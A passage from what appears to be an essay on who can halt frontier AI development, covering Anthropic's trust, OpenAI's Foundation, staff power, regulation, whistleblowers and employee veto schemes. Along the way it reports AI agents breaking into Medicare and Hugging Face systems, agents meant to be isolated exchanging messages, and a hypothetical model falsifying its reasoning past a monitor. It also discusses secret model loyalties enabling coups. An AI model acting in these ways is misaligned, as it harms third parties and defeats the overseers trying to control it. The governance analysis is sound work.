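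Trustees may also lack the expertise to judge a model for themselves. Anthropic's prospectus describes a body with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. But when Bernanke joined, the company described the four trustees' experience as global health, national security, law, policy and economics. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Bernanke is well qualified to advise on AI's effects on employment, but he would have to ask someone else, probably an Anthropic employee, whether a model hides its reasoning.

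The trust has used its power to choose directors. There is no publicly known case of it removing a director to change a decision, or of the directors it chose outvoting the others to stop a model.

### The founders' votes and the trust's survival

Before the listing, a sufficiently large supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust and remove the directors it had appointed, according to Gioino (2026) in *Harvard Law*, who calls this a "kill switch".

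The listing changed the balance of votes. Lichtenberg notes that Anthropic has five classes of common stock and sells only one of them to the public. If the same kind of supermajority can still end the trust, and the founders' 50.1 per cent of the votes counts towards it, neither the founders nor the other shareholders can end it alone. At a two-thirds threshold, for example, the founders would need about a third of the remaining votes.

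Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and he expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. Stokel-Walker says changing the structure would be very difficult because several parties would have to agree. On either account, the power to remove the trust has shifted from ordinary investors towards people who work at the company.

Anthropic's seven founders control much more of the company than they own. Dario Amodei had about 2 per cent before the listing and the other six had roughly equal holdings, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, so together they owned about 14 per cent. They still have billions of dollars each at stake, and they know far more about the company's models than the trustees do. But their 50.1 per cent of the votes does not let them choose the trust's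 four directors, who can outvote the other three and could dismiss Amodei as chief executive.

Meta and xAI have no comparable body. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60 per cent of the votes at Meta. A director who tried to halt a model against his wishes would therefore need his support to be re-elected. Shares with extra votes give Elon Musk a similar advantage at SpaceX, which owns xAI. At both companies, a safety halt that the founder opposes is unlikely to last.

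### Fried's criticism

Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, thinks directors who can override investors for the sake of a mission are dangerous because they answer to nobody. He and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate, argue in their 2026 paper *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that such directors can harm both the investors and the mission.

Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who would choose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold their pension funds' holdings in Unilever, and its market value fell by more than $20 billion over the next few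 months. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream, which the directors had wanted to prevent.

Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023. The directors thought Altman could not be trusted to lead a safe OpenAI, but he is still in charge and they are gone. Fried believes the new arrangement constrains the Foundation's directors no more than the old one did. He prefers Anthropic's trust as it stood before the listing, because trustees who knew investors could remove them would back down before going too far. He still considers it untested and would want to see it work for 10 or 15 years.

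One argument against letting investors remove trustees is that mission directors are supposed to be independent of investors. A halt can be much better for the public but worse for every shareholder. Trustees who ordered such a halt would be doing their job, but investors with the power to remove them would have a financial reason to do so. A trust that backs down whenever investors strongly object adds little to an ordinary board.

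Fried is right that independence creates a problem, though, because trustees could also be wrong. Frazier calls the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and Anthropic's founders helped choose the first ones. The trust exists for a purpose and not for named beneficiaries, so no beneficiary could sue the trustees for neglecting that purpose. Anthropic can enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of shareholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough, but the trustees are supposed to resist the interests of both.

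Trustees could answer to a public official instead of investors. The OpenAI Foundation has to explain its conduct to California's attorney general, which makes it more accountable in Bovens's sense than the trust is. Members of one of its committees must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and the Foundation must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or any weakening of its right to appoint directors. Either side can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco. An attorney general may not know when a model is too dangerous to release and can't attend to OpenAI every week but, unlike investors, has no shares in the company.

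This arrangement could also weaken. Neither side can end the agreement alone, but if the structure makes it hard to take OpenAI public at a good price, Fried would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to change the agreement.

The history is also weaker evidence than Fried suggests. He has only three cases, and the directors in two of them faced different opponents. Unilever owned Ben & Jerry's and could sell the business. Nobody owned the OpenAI nonprofit, and investors pressed for Altman's return without success until the staff threatened to leave. A kill switch for investors would have made the 2023 board more cautious without making the staff more willing to follow its decisions.

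### The bodies and the staff compared

The table includes Zuckerberg as the clearest example of founder control, and treats staff as a group.

| | What it can stop | What it knows | What it stands to gain | To whom it answers | Has it used its power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Any company decision, by replacing directors | Much of what the company's board knows | Money for grants, from a 26% stake | State attorneys general | The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023; staff reversed it |
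| Safety and Security Committee | A release; perhaps training | What the board hears, and answers to its own questions | The Foundation's grants | The Foundation's board | Two formal delays by May 2026 |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Any company decision, slowly, by replacing directors | Mainly what the company tells it | Pay for trustees' time | Hardly anyone | It has chosen directors; no known halt |
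| Anthropic's founders | Most proposals that need a shareholder vote | Almost everything | Billions in shares, most of them pledged to charity | The board, as executives | They run the company |
| Zuckerberg at Meta | Almost anything | Almost everything | A very large shareholding | No one who can outvote him | He runs the company |
| Staff | Whatever enough of them refuse to accept | First-hand test results, unevenly shared | Shares, often worth millions | Managers individually; nobody as a group | Google in 2018, OpenAI in 2023 |

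The trustees have the least money at stake but are among the furthest from the evidence, while founders and staff have the evidence but also own shares. The committee falls somewhere between them, and it is the only one of these bodies whose chair has testified under oath about formal requests to delay a model on safety grounds.

### What boards and staff can do for each other

A board has little power if staff will not follow it, as OpenAI's directors discovered in 2023. The 2025 agreement does not change this, because the Foundation can appoint all of the company's directors but cannot make researchers stay.

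However, a delay of a few weeks does employees little harm, so hardly anyone would resign over it, and the committee's two delays and the pauses of summer 2026 passed without a revolt. A year's halt might cut the value of everyone's shares and let competitors get ahead. The committee's record is therefore reassuring about short delays, but it is much weaker evidence about whether staff would accept the kind of halt that might be needed to prevent a catastrophe.

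Staff can also help enforce a board's orders. If the committee halted a release and executives decided to go ahead anyway, the Foundation could replace the directors or sue to enforce its contract, but either might take too long. Engineers could stop the release the same day by refusing to put the model online. They would be using the same leverage as the staff who brought Altman back, but to uphold a decision by people who have the authority to make it and must answer to someone else for it.

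Staff can also give a board information. In 2023 OpenAI's directors relied heavily on one executive, Mira Murati. A committee that regularly questioned the people who ran the tests could compare their accounts and would be harder for an executive to mislead. In May 2026 it might have asked why AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another were exchanging messages.

Fear of dismissal makes such conversations less likely. The agreement with California entitles the committee's chair to see the board's papers but doesn't give employees a right to approach the committee. Any researchers the Foundation borrowed would still depend on the company's managers for pay and promotion. After the dismissals of October 2026, a cautious employee might reasonably wonder whether sending Kolter the results of a failed test would count as mishandling sensitive information.

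Anthropic's trustees need such help even more. If they had heard only from executives, they would probably have needed Mills's report to learn that some employees thought executives had lost touch with the risks.

But staff who inform the trust could also defeat it. Suppose directors appointed by the trustees halted the training of a new model against the founders' wishes. If Mowshowitz is right about the prospectus, the founders could overrule the trust with the employees' votes. Even if he is wrong, staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did. In both cases, the halt would last only if enough employees supported it despite any loss in the value of their shares.

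## Regulators and legislators as alternatives

OpenAI's staff could defeat their board in 2023 because they could take jobs elsewhere. If a law halted the same kind of training at every company in the country, a researcher who resigned over the halt could not resume the work at a domestic competitor. Staff would lose most of their leverage and one of their better reasons for using it, the fear that a less careful company will get ahead.

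A government also has a better claim than a workforce to decide how much danger the public should accept. The all-affected principle implies that outsiders should have some say, and they usually get it by electing a legislature. Voters cannot remove 700 researchers, but they can remove a governor or an attorney general who handles AI badly, although they have to wait for an election and will be judging many other things at the same time.

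This claim is much weaker across borders. Görgen (2026) recounts in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government through a public mailbox on 10 September. Australians have no vote on the American officials who supervise OpenAI. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch government in November, the signatories accepted that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone.

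Governments are also slow. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, its AI safety law, in June 2025, but it takes effect only in January 2027. In September 2026 five legislators who had sponsored state AI laws in New York, California and Illinois admitted that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on the companies to negotiate among themselves a framework that third parties could verify for pacing development. They did not want the framework to replace legislation.

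Officials usually know less about a model than the people they regulate. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in a House task force's report, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A regulator could hire its own experts, but it would have to compete with companies that pay their staff more than $1 million a year. The industry also spends heavily on elections, as do some of its employees, who helped fund Bores's own campaign for Congress.

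A government may want powerful AI as much as any company. In September Trump said he would "never stifle" the technology's growth and described a race with China that has no second place (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Earlier in the year the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept fewer limits on military use. Officials who think they are in a race may refuse to order a halt that a company's staff would support.

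### What public bodies can stop

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. If a company fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.15*, 2025), about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

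The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) does not give any official the power to forbid a release or stop a training run. Lawmakers wrote that they intended to create more transparency and that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care. A company does risk a penalty if it releases a dangerous model after promising in its framework to withhold it, but companies write these frameworks themselves.

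New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, when it will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The state will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million before the final amendments, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A new office in the state's financial regulator can also make rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes, so the law could become more demanding. But state laws such as New York's face federal opposition. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

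The European Union has a more direct power. From August 2026, its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows the European Commission to request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers could remove a model from the European market, but the company could keep training it in California.

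It is less clear how far such laws cover models that a company uses only internally, like those that broke into Hugging Face. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 American and European legal texts, some of them only proposals. They found that most could be read to cover more than public release, and that some explicitly included internal use. Many of these readings depend on how a court or regulator interprets "deploy".

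The US government has so far held back models without any law written for the purpose. Fortune (2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. Staff have never publicly forced a company to withdraw a model, so on this evidence the government has the stronger veto over releases. But export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners, so they would be an awkward way to stop a company from training a dangerous model in an American data centre.

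Congress has not filled the gap. At the end of September, Duball wrote that it was at an impasse and that Trump still opposed federal legislation. Görgen reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks to the Senate majority leader the same week.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The companies agreed to put internal controls on their models, make a team responsible for preventing models from hacking other systems, hire an external auditor and have a board committee review the results.

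An enforceable veto requires both someone who can forbid a decision and a penalty for ignoring them, and the accord provides neither. Each company hires its own auditor, whose reports go to the company's board, and Görgen points out that no public authority receives them. If an auditor found that the controls on a new model had failed, only the company could decide to delay the model. Duball adds that the White House announced no means of enforcement.

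*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed on dates. They are to hire auditors and form their monitoring teams by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date. These commitments remain voluntary and include no deadline for the auditors to finish.

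The government can still put pressure on a company that breaks its word. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The export controls earlier in the year give executives reason to take that warning seriously. But officials decide whether to apply such pressure, and outsiders cannot compel them to. The accord acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps", but breaking them would be unlawful only once they were codified.

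### The July petition

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several AI companies published the petition "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories argued that AI could soon accelerate its own development beyond anyone's control, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone.

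The signatories wanted governments to prepare the means of slowing AI but did not ask anyone to slow it yet, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Many reports nonetheless described the letter as a call for a slowdown, including ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

Published counts differ because people kept signing. On the first day, akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) saved a copy of the list, which then had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Mowshowitz counted 1,224. The highest exact figure is 1,324, from software developer Simon Willison's blog, which is consistent with the "more than 1,300" that Congressman Josh Gottheimer gave on 4 August.

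The signatories included senior leaders such as Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The petition is therefore poor evidence of what staff would demand against their leaders' wishes. An OpenAI engineer who signed was agreeing with the company's public position, at least by the end of that week.

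OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the petition, while Meta declined to comment. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, Gottheimer (2026) called for mandatory rules, which went further than the signatories had. The four steps in the White House accord concern controls inside each company and do not include the international effort the petition requested. The United States and China had agreed the week before to set up a channel for AI incidents, but Trump said he saw little reason to cooperate more while America was ahead.

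Staff need much less justification for a petition like this than for a veto. The signatories did not threaten to leave, and if officials disagreed, they could refuse and the companies would carry on as before. Outsiders could argue against the idea before anything changed, and any resulting rule would come from people with the authority to make it. Staff who wanted the government to end a halt could petition in the same way, so someone can defend the procedure without first deciding whether AI development should speed up or slow down.

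The signatories still had advantages that other petitioners lack. Officials listen to a chief scientist, and Altman had been discussing the subject with the White House. An agreement on pacing might also protect the leading companies from newer competitors. Officials therefore have reason to consult people outside the industry too. Staff would need a stronger justification for threatening to stop work unless the government adopted their proposal, because they would then be trying to decide in its place.

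### Stoller's objection

Matt Stoller, who writes about monopoly power, thinks the people who build AI should not decide how society governs it. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026) accuses executives of having "engineered a slow-motion panic" while preparing to become richer. He also criticizes staff, naming Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, and predicts that Anthropic's listing will create many "AI doomer billionaires and millionaires".

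The companies have given him some reason for concern, since a company that can choose what counts as an incident can make its record look better than it is. According to Görgen, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to create their own standards body, which would define how companies report incidents. OpenAI left the Medicare intrusion off the list of incidents it published with its own reporting protocol.

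Stoller's argument about power fits staff better than his account of motives does. Many employees own enough stock to profit from rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. But Coxon gave up his equity, and the employees who spoke to reporters in November were criticising their executives, so they were probably not trying to help them promote a panic. Even sincere and selfless employees would be imposing their own view of acceptable risk on everyone else if they forced a company to restart training, so Stoller's objection is as strong against that kind of employee veto as it is against executives.

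This objection is weaker against the petition, which left the decision to governments, though the signatories and OpenAI did influence how officials would see the problem. It barely applies to staff who supply evidence. A doctor who works for a drug company can testify about side effects without deciding whether the drug stays on sale. If regulators refused to hear from anyone who builds AI, they would lose the witnesses most likely to have seen a failed test.

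### Whistleblowers

Suppose a researcher discovers that her company skipped a test that its published framework requires. She could keep quiet, resign or organise a letter. If the law protects whistleblowers, she can instead send her evidence to the attorney general, who can demand the company's records, question her colleagues and sue. Her shares and loyalties then matter less, because the attorney general can check what she reported and decide what to do.

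In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that they were "among the few people" who could hold the companies accountable while governments did not. They complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies, The Hill reports. A more recent case shows the problem with raising concerns only inside a company. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI employees warned managers that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during tests, according to New York Times reporting that Görgen summarises. They were told that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

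SB 53 now protects employees who tell regulators or their employer about a breach of the law or a danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The state keeps these reports out of public records. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of them every year, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

However, SB 53's special protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone like Coxon, who worked on making models more capable, might not qualify. Other staff can rely on California's general whistleblower law, but that mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, and a dangerous release may be legal. SB 53 also doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist or an outside evaluator. Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI dismissed him over his communication with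 METR, could not have relied on it for those conversations alone.

A whistleblower who faces retaliation can sue under SB 53 but can win only an injunction and legal fees, according to Regulatory Oversight (2025). A court might order the company to rehire her, but she could not claim damages under that law for the harm to her career. With millions of dollars in unvested shares at stake, many employees would hesitate even if they expected to win.

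Now that Anthropic has listed its shares, federal securities law gives its staff some further protection, but only for reporting matters such as fraud against investors. The EU's AI Act extends Europe's general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act. This probably helps staff in London less than those in Paris or Dublin.

Whistleblower protection is also only as useful as the recipient's power to act on a report. If a researcher proved to California's attorney general that a model was too dangerous to release, the attorney general could sue if the developer had violated its own framework or, in OpenAI's case, use his separate agreement with the company. But if another developer had followed its framework and reported everything the law requires, SB 53 would give him no way to stop the release.

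## Limited and answerable forms of employee power

A whistleblower can report a dangerous release but cannot delay it, while staff who threaten to resign together can stop almost anything without being accountable to anyone. A company could instead give employees limited powers, such as refusing unlawful orders, stopping a dangerous activity until someone else reviews it, or electing a colleague to its board or safety committee. Each arrangement's safety depends on who holds the power, what triggers it, who reviews its use and how people could abuse it.

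### Refusing to help with a crime or a coup

An engineer whose manager tells her to falsify a safety report for a regulator may refuse without overruling the board, because a board has no authority to order a crime. She acts alone and claims no say over what the company does next.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains why refusals like hers could matter to a whole country. People trying to seize power illegally have needed soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and an attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. Advanced AI could do their work instead. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The leader of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that an army might later buy and trust. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for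 hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

For now, the leaders of AI companies need many people's help to do any of this. A chief executive who wanted a model to be secretly loyal to him would probably have to involve the people who prepare its training data, then get it past others who test it and monitor its use. Any of them could refuse and raise the alarm.

A right to refuse should cover orders to break the law and orders to help someone escape legal limits on their power, such as an order to delete logs that would reveal a hidden loyalty. It would not have let Google's staff refuse to work on the 2026 Pentagon deal merely because they thought the deal was wrong. The second category is vaguer than the first, so an employee might stretch it to cover an ordinary government contract. But a right that covered only crimes would not help if the people seeking power had already changed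 the law.

A court or an independent tribunal could judge an employee's refusal afterwards, while the company kept her on full pay. If she had no reasonable grounds, the company could discipline her as it would anyone else who refused to work.

Executives might also try to use the right against a board. A chief executive could tell staff that the directors' order to halt training was unlawful and invite them to carry on. The right should therefore let employees decline a task, but never continue one after an order to stop.

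A more basic weakness is that people may not recognise what they are helping with. Someone who adds 10,000 examples to a training set may have no idea that a few hundred of them teach the model whom to obey. And if she does refuse, her manager can ask someone else. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the rule that two officers must turn separate keys to launch a nuclear weapon. An AI company could likewise require people from several teams to approve any change in whom a model obeys, so that a single refusal would block it.

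### Stopping work until someone reviews it

On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who notices a fault can pull the andon cord without asking permission. A team leader usually comes within seconds to review the problem, and the line stops only if the two of them cannot fix it before the car leaves that part of the line.

American rules for offshore oil and gas platforms give everyone on board a similar power, called stop-work authority. Anyone who sees an imminent danger of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm may order the work to stop, and the people doing it must comply immediately. Work resumes when the person with ultimate authority on the platform decides the danger has passed and records the decision in writing. This review is quick, but it isn't independent because that person answers to the company that loses money during the stoppage.

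An AI tester who sees a model escape its test environment is in much the same position as an offshore platform worker who sees a gas leak, and a company can usually resume a paused training run from a saved copy. But the platform worker may die if the leak is ignored, whereas an AI researcher who stops a release may lose money to protect strangers. Researchers with large shareholdings are probably more likely to underuse the right to stop work than to overuse it. Evidence about a model is also harder to interpret than a gas leak, so a review may take weeks. Stopping work can itself be unsafe, so the right should not let anyone block a security fix or keep a dangerous model running.

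Rosenbacke and colleagues would give the main power to stop an AI company to an outside supervisor with a team inside the company. The supervisor could block a short, published list of actions: training above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment. The companies would pay for the supervisors through a common fund, so that no company paid its own supervisor. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want rules on what evidence a stop requires and how long it lasts, a right to a fast appeal, and a record of who overrode a warning and why.

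The supervisor would also have to record its decisions not to act. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, but it never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. A supervisor of an AI company could fail in the same way, particularly if it depended on the company for expertise and its staff hoped to work there later.

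Rosenbacke and colleagues propose four tests for any company that says someone can stop it. The company should name the person, give the date from which the arrangement applies, publish a number that others can check, and show that someone has used the power to stop it or tested that power in front of an independent observer. If nobody has, the company should admit it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does fairly well on these tests because its named chair testified to two delays, but no independent observer has publicly confirmed either. The number of stops can mislead, since frequent stops may reflect either vigilant supervision or careless work. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number of decisions that changed after someone challenged them is more useful.

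These tests are sensible but untried at AI companies. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that their examples from other industries illustrate principles and don't prove that the same methods will work for AI. Three of the four authors develop tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in companies adopting this approach.

Employees could share the veto with a supervisor. A few employees could stop a decision for a few days, and only the supervisor could extend the stop. Employees might still time a stop to hurt a rival team or gain leverage in a pay dispute, but a quick review would limit the damage. Managers could undermine the veto less visibly, by defining the grounds for a stop so narrowly that nothing qualified or by failing to promote people who used it.

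A company that was the only one to accept binding stops would also fall behind its competitors. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the stops should take effect only once a set number of companies have signed up, the way many treaties do.

### Elected directors in Germany

German companies have had elected worker directors since the early 1950s, under a system called codetermination. An executive board runs the business, while a supervisory board appoints and monitors the executives and can dismiss them. Workers elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with 501 to 2,000 employees. In larger companies they elect half, but the chair, who generally represents the shareholders, can break a tie. OpenAI and Anthropic would both be in the larger group under German law. The elections are secret, and a worker director has the same vote as any other director.

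The effect of worker directors is hard to measure because companies that have them differ from those that don't in size and many other ways. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2020), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, got around this problem using a change in German law. Until 1994, almost every German stock corporation, however small, had to give workers a third of its board seats. A last-minute political compromise then abolished the rule for companies with 500 employees or fewer that incorporated on or after 10 August 1994, while older companies had to keep it. Two similar companies founded a few months apart could therefore have permanently different boards.

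Jäger and colleagues compared corporations formed in the two years before that date with those formed in the two years after. To check that a company's age did not explain the results, they made the same comparison among limited liability companies, which the change did not affect. They found that worker directors made little or no difference to pay. Their estimates of the effect ranged from 0.4 to 2.3 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero, and their main comparison ruled out an effect above about 4 per cent.

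Jäger and colleagues found no evidence for the prediction by critics of codetermination that workers would use their board seats to take more of the profits and that investors would then put in less money. Companies with worker directors had, if anything, more buildings, equipment and other fixed assets per worker. The central estimates of the difference are above 50 per cent, but they are so uncertain that it could be close to zero.

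Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, report that worker representation had small positive effects on wages in Finland, which introduced it in 1991 for firms with at least 150 employees. Productivity rose more clearly than wages. Finnish firms and workers negotiate the form of representation, which often amounts to sharing information. Jäger and Schoefer also found no significant change in wages or economic growth after ten reforms across Europe. They suggest that such effects are small because shareholders can nearly always outvote worker directors, many European workplaces already consult their staff informally, and unions and labour laws already deal with many of the same problems.

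This is good evidence that a company can give its staff a minority of board seats without much harm to itself. The researchers measured wages, investment and productivity, but not accidents or pollution, so their results don't show whether the public would be safer. Few of the German companies in the main comparison had more than 500 employees, and probably few of their workers had millions of dollars in shares.

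The result on investment might even be a warning. Jäger and colleagues quote a worker director at Siemens who said that codetermination aimed to secure the company's long-term future through investment and innovation. That could mean new machinery at a factory, but at an AI company a director with the same outlook might vote for a larger training run.

### United Airlines

Employees at United Airlines had far more formal power than German workers do. In 1994 its pilots, machinists and many non-union staff accepted cuts in pay and benefits in return for 55 per cent of the parent company's stock. They also got three of the twelve board seats, one each for the pilots' union, the machinists' union and salaried staff. The flight attendants did not take part.

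The unions soon influenced who led the company. John Edwardson, the president, was expected to become chief executive but left in 1998 after the unions opposed his promotion. James Goodwin got the job instead. In October 2001 he warned employees that the airline might "perish" the following year. The unions demanded his removal, and he resigned within weeks. United filed for bankruptcy in December 2002. The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the slump in air travel caused much of the damage, so the bankruptcy does not show that employee ownership failed.

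In the summer of 2000, United's pilots refused to work overtime while negotiating a new contract, and the airline cancelled thousands of flights. The pilots were the largest group of employee shareholders and had their own director, yet they still put pressure on the company by withholding labour. If OpenAI gave its staff seats on the board, employees could likewise lose a board vote and then threaten to leave.

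United's experience also supports Henry Hansmann's point that workers in different jobs want different things, since the pilots, machinists and flight attendants could not agree on whether to become owners. It offers much less evidence about safety, because the disputes were over pay and leadership, and a federal regulator decided whether United's planes were fit to fly, whatever its shareholders wanted. No regulator has comparable authority over AI models.

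### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's worker directors held half the seats on its supervisory board during a fraud that harmed the public. From 2007 to 2015, the company fitted at least 11 million vehicles with software that cheated emissions tests. Some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Prosecutors charged six executives and employees, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

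In *The Bug at Volkswagen* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016), Charles Elson and two co-authors put part of the blame for the company's emissions scandal on codetermination. A board is supposed to make sure that managers supervise employees properly, but worker directors owe their seats to those employees. Shareholders' directors often respond by settling matters privately with managers, so the full board learns less. At Volkswagen, the controlling family, the state government of Lower Saxony and the workers all wanted the company to grow, and they had little reason to ask how it was achieving that growth.

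Bodie (2019), in *Worker Participation, Sustainability, and the Puzzle of the Volkswagen Emissions Scandal*, blames the scandal on dictatorial leadership and a cosy relationship between managers and labour leaders. He thinks Volkswagen needed more worker participation at every level because its internal management was still a traditional hierarchy.

*Employee Participation in Corporate Governance and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Gelter, 2016) gives the most convincing explanation. Workers, like shareholders, usually gain when their company does well, so both groups probably benefited from the cheating until it was discovered. On this view, an effective legal compliance system matters more than who elects the directors. Worker directors were no better than the others at preventing the fraud, though they may have been no worse.

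A leadership dispute at Volkswagen a few months before the scandal became public resembles OpenAI's crisis. Ferdinand Piëch, who chaired the supervisory board, was disappointed with the company's performance and tried to remove the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn. The leader of the works council, which represents staff, backed Winterkorn, as did Lower Saxony and some of Piëch's relatives. Piëch resigned instead. Volkswagen's workers had elected representatives and legal rights, but they helped a chief executive defeat the person responsible for overseeing him.

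Many Volkswagen employees must have known about the software that cheated emissions tests, but outside researchers exposed it after finding emissions they couldn't explain. An AI company that gave staff a seat on its safety committee would therefore also need to protect employees who took first-hand evidence to their representative, and to have outside testers who could find what insiders concealed.

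Stix and colleagues recommend that each AI company set up a board to oversee its internal use of its most advanced models. One or two members elected by employees could sit on such a board or on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, with full access to test results but too few votes to force a release. They would have to disclose their shareholdings, but executives might still promote a friendly candidate, or a candidate might campaign on protecting the share price. An elected member would answer to colleagues at the next election but not to the public, which is a good reason to give the member information and a minority vote rather than a veto.

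### A disputed release

These safeguards could work together as follows. The numbers are invented and a real company would have to adjust them.

1. Ten employees who have worked on or tested a model may file an objection to its release. They state their evidence, what would change their minds, and how much stock they own.
2. The release waits for up to 14 days. Within three days, everyone with access to the test results votes in a secret ballot. If fewer than a fifth want a delay, the wait ends.
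3. Executives answer the objection in writing within five days.
4. An outside reviewer, whom the company can neither choose nor dismiss, decides by day 14 whether to end the delay or extend it once, by up to 30 days, for specific tests.
5. After that, only the board or a public authority can hold back the model.

Suppose 12 testers object because a model gave a false account of its reasoning in 9 of 200 trials. Of the 400 people with access to the results, 310 vote, and 190 of them want a delay. Each ballot records the voter's shareholding only as a broad range, so that nobody can identify a voter:

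| Value of shares | Votes cast | For a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1 million | 90 | 70 (78 per cent) |
| $1 million to $10 million | 140 | 85 (61 per cent) |
| Over $10 million | 80 | 35 (44 per cent) |

The reviewer might suspect that money influenced the richest voters, but those voters have probably worked at the company longest and may understand the model better. Voters therefore also state on the ballot whether they have read the trial records. Forty have, and 33 of them want a delay, which shows the reviewer that the voters who know the evidence best are the most worried.

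The executives reply that an automatic monitor will catch false explanations before they reach customers. The reviewer runs the monitor on the nine bad trials, finds that it missed three, and extends the delay by 30 days so that the company can improve the monitor and test it again. If the improved monitor still misses false explanations, the reviewer can warn the board but cannot delay the release a second time. The majority in the ballot helped the reviewer judge how seriously to take the objection and whom to question, but it did not decide anything.

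This procedure would make the objectors accountable in Bovens's sense, because they would have to explain themselves to someone who could question them, judge their conduct and impose consequences. Six months later, the reviewer would check whether they had disclosed their evidence and shareholdings honestly. Anyone who had invented a test result would lose the right to object and could be dismissed, but there would be no penalty for a reasonable mistake. The reviewer would publish a summary of the case without the objectors' names.

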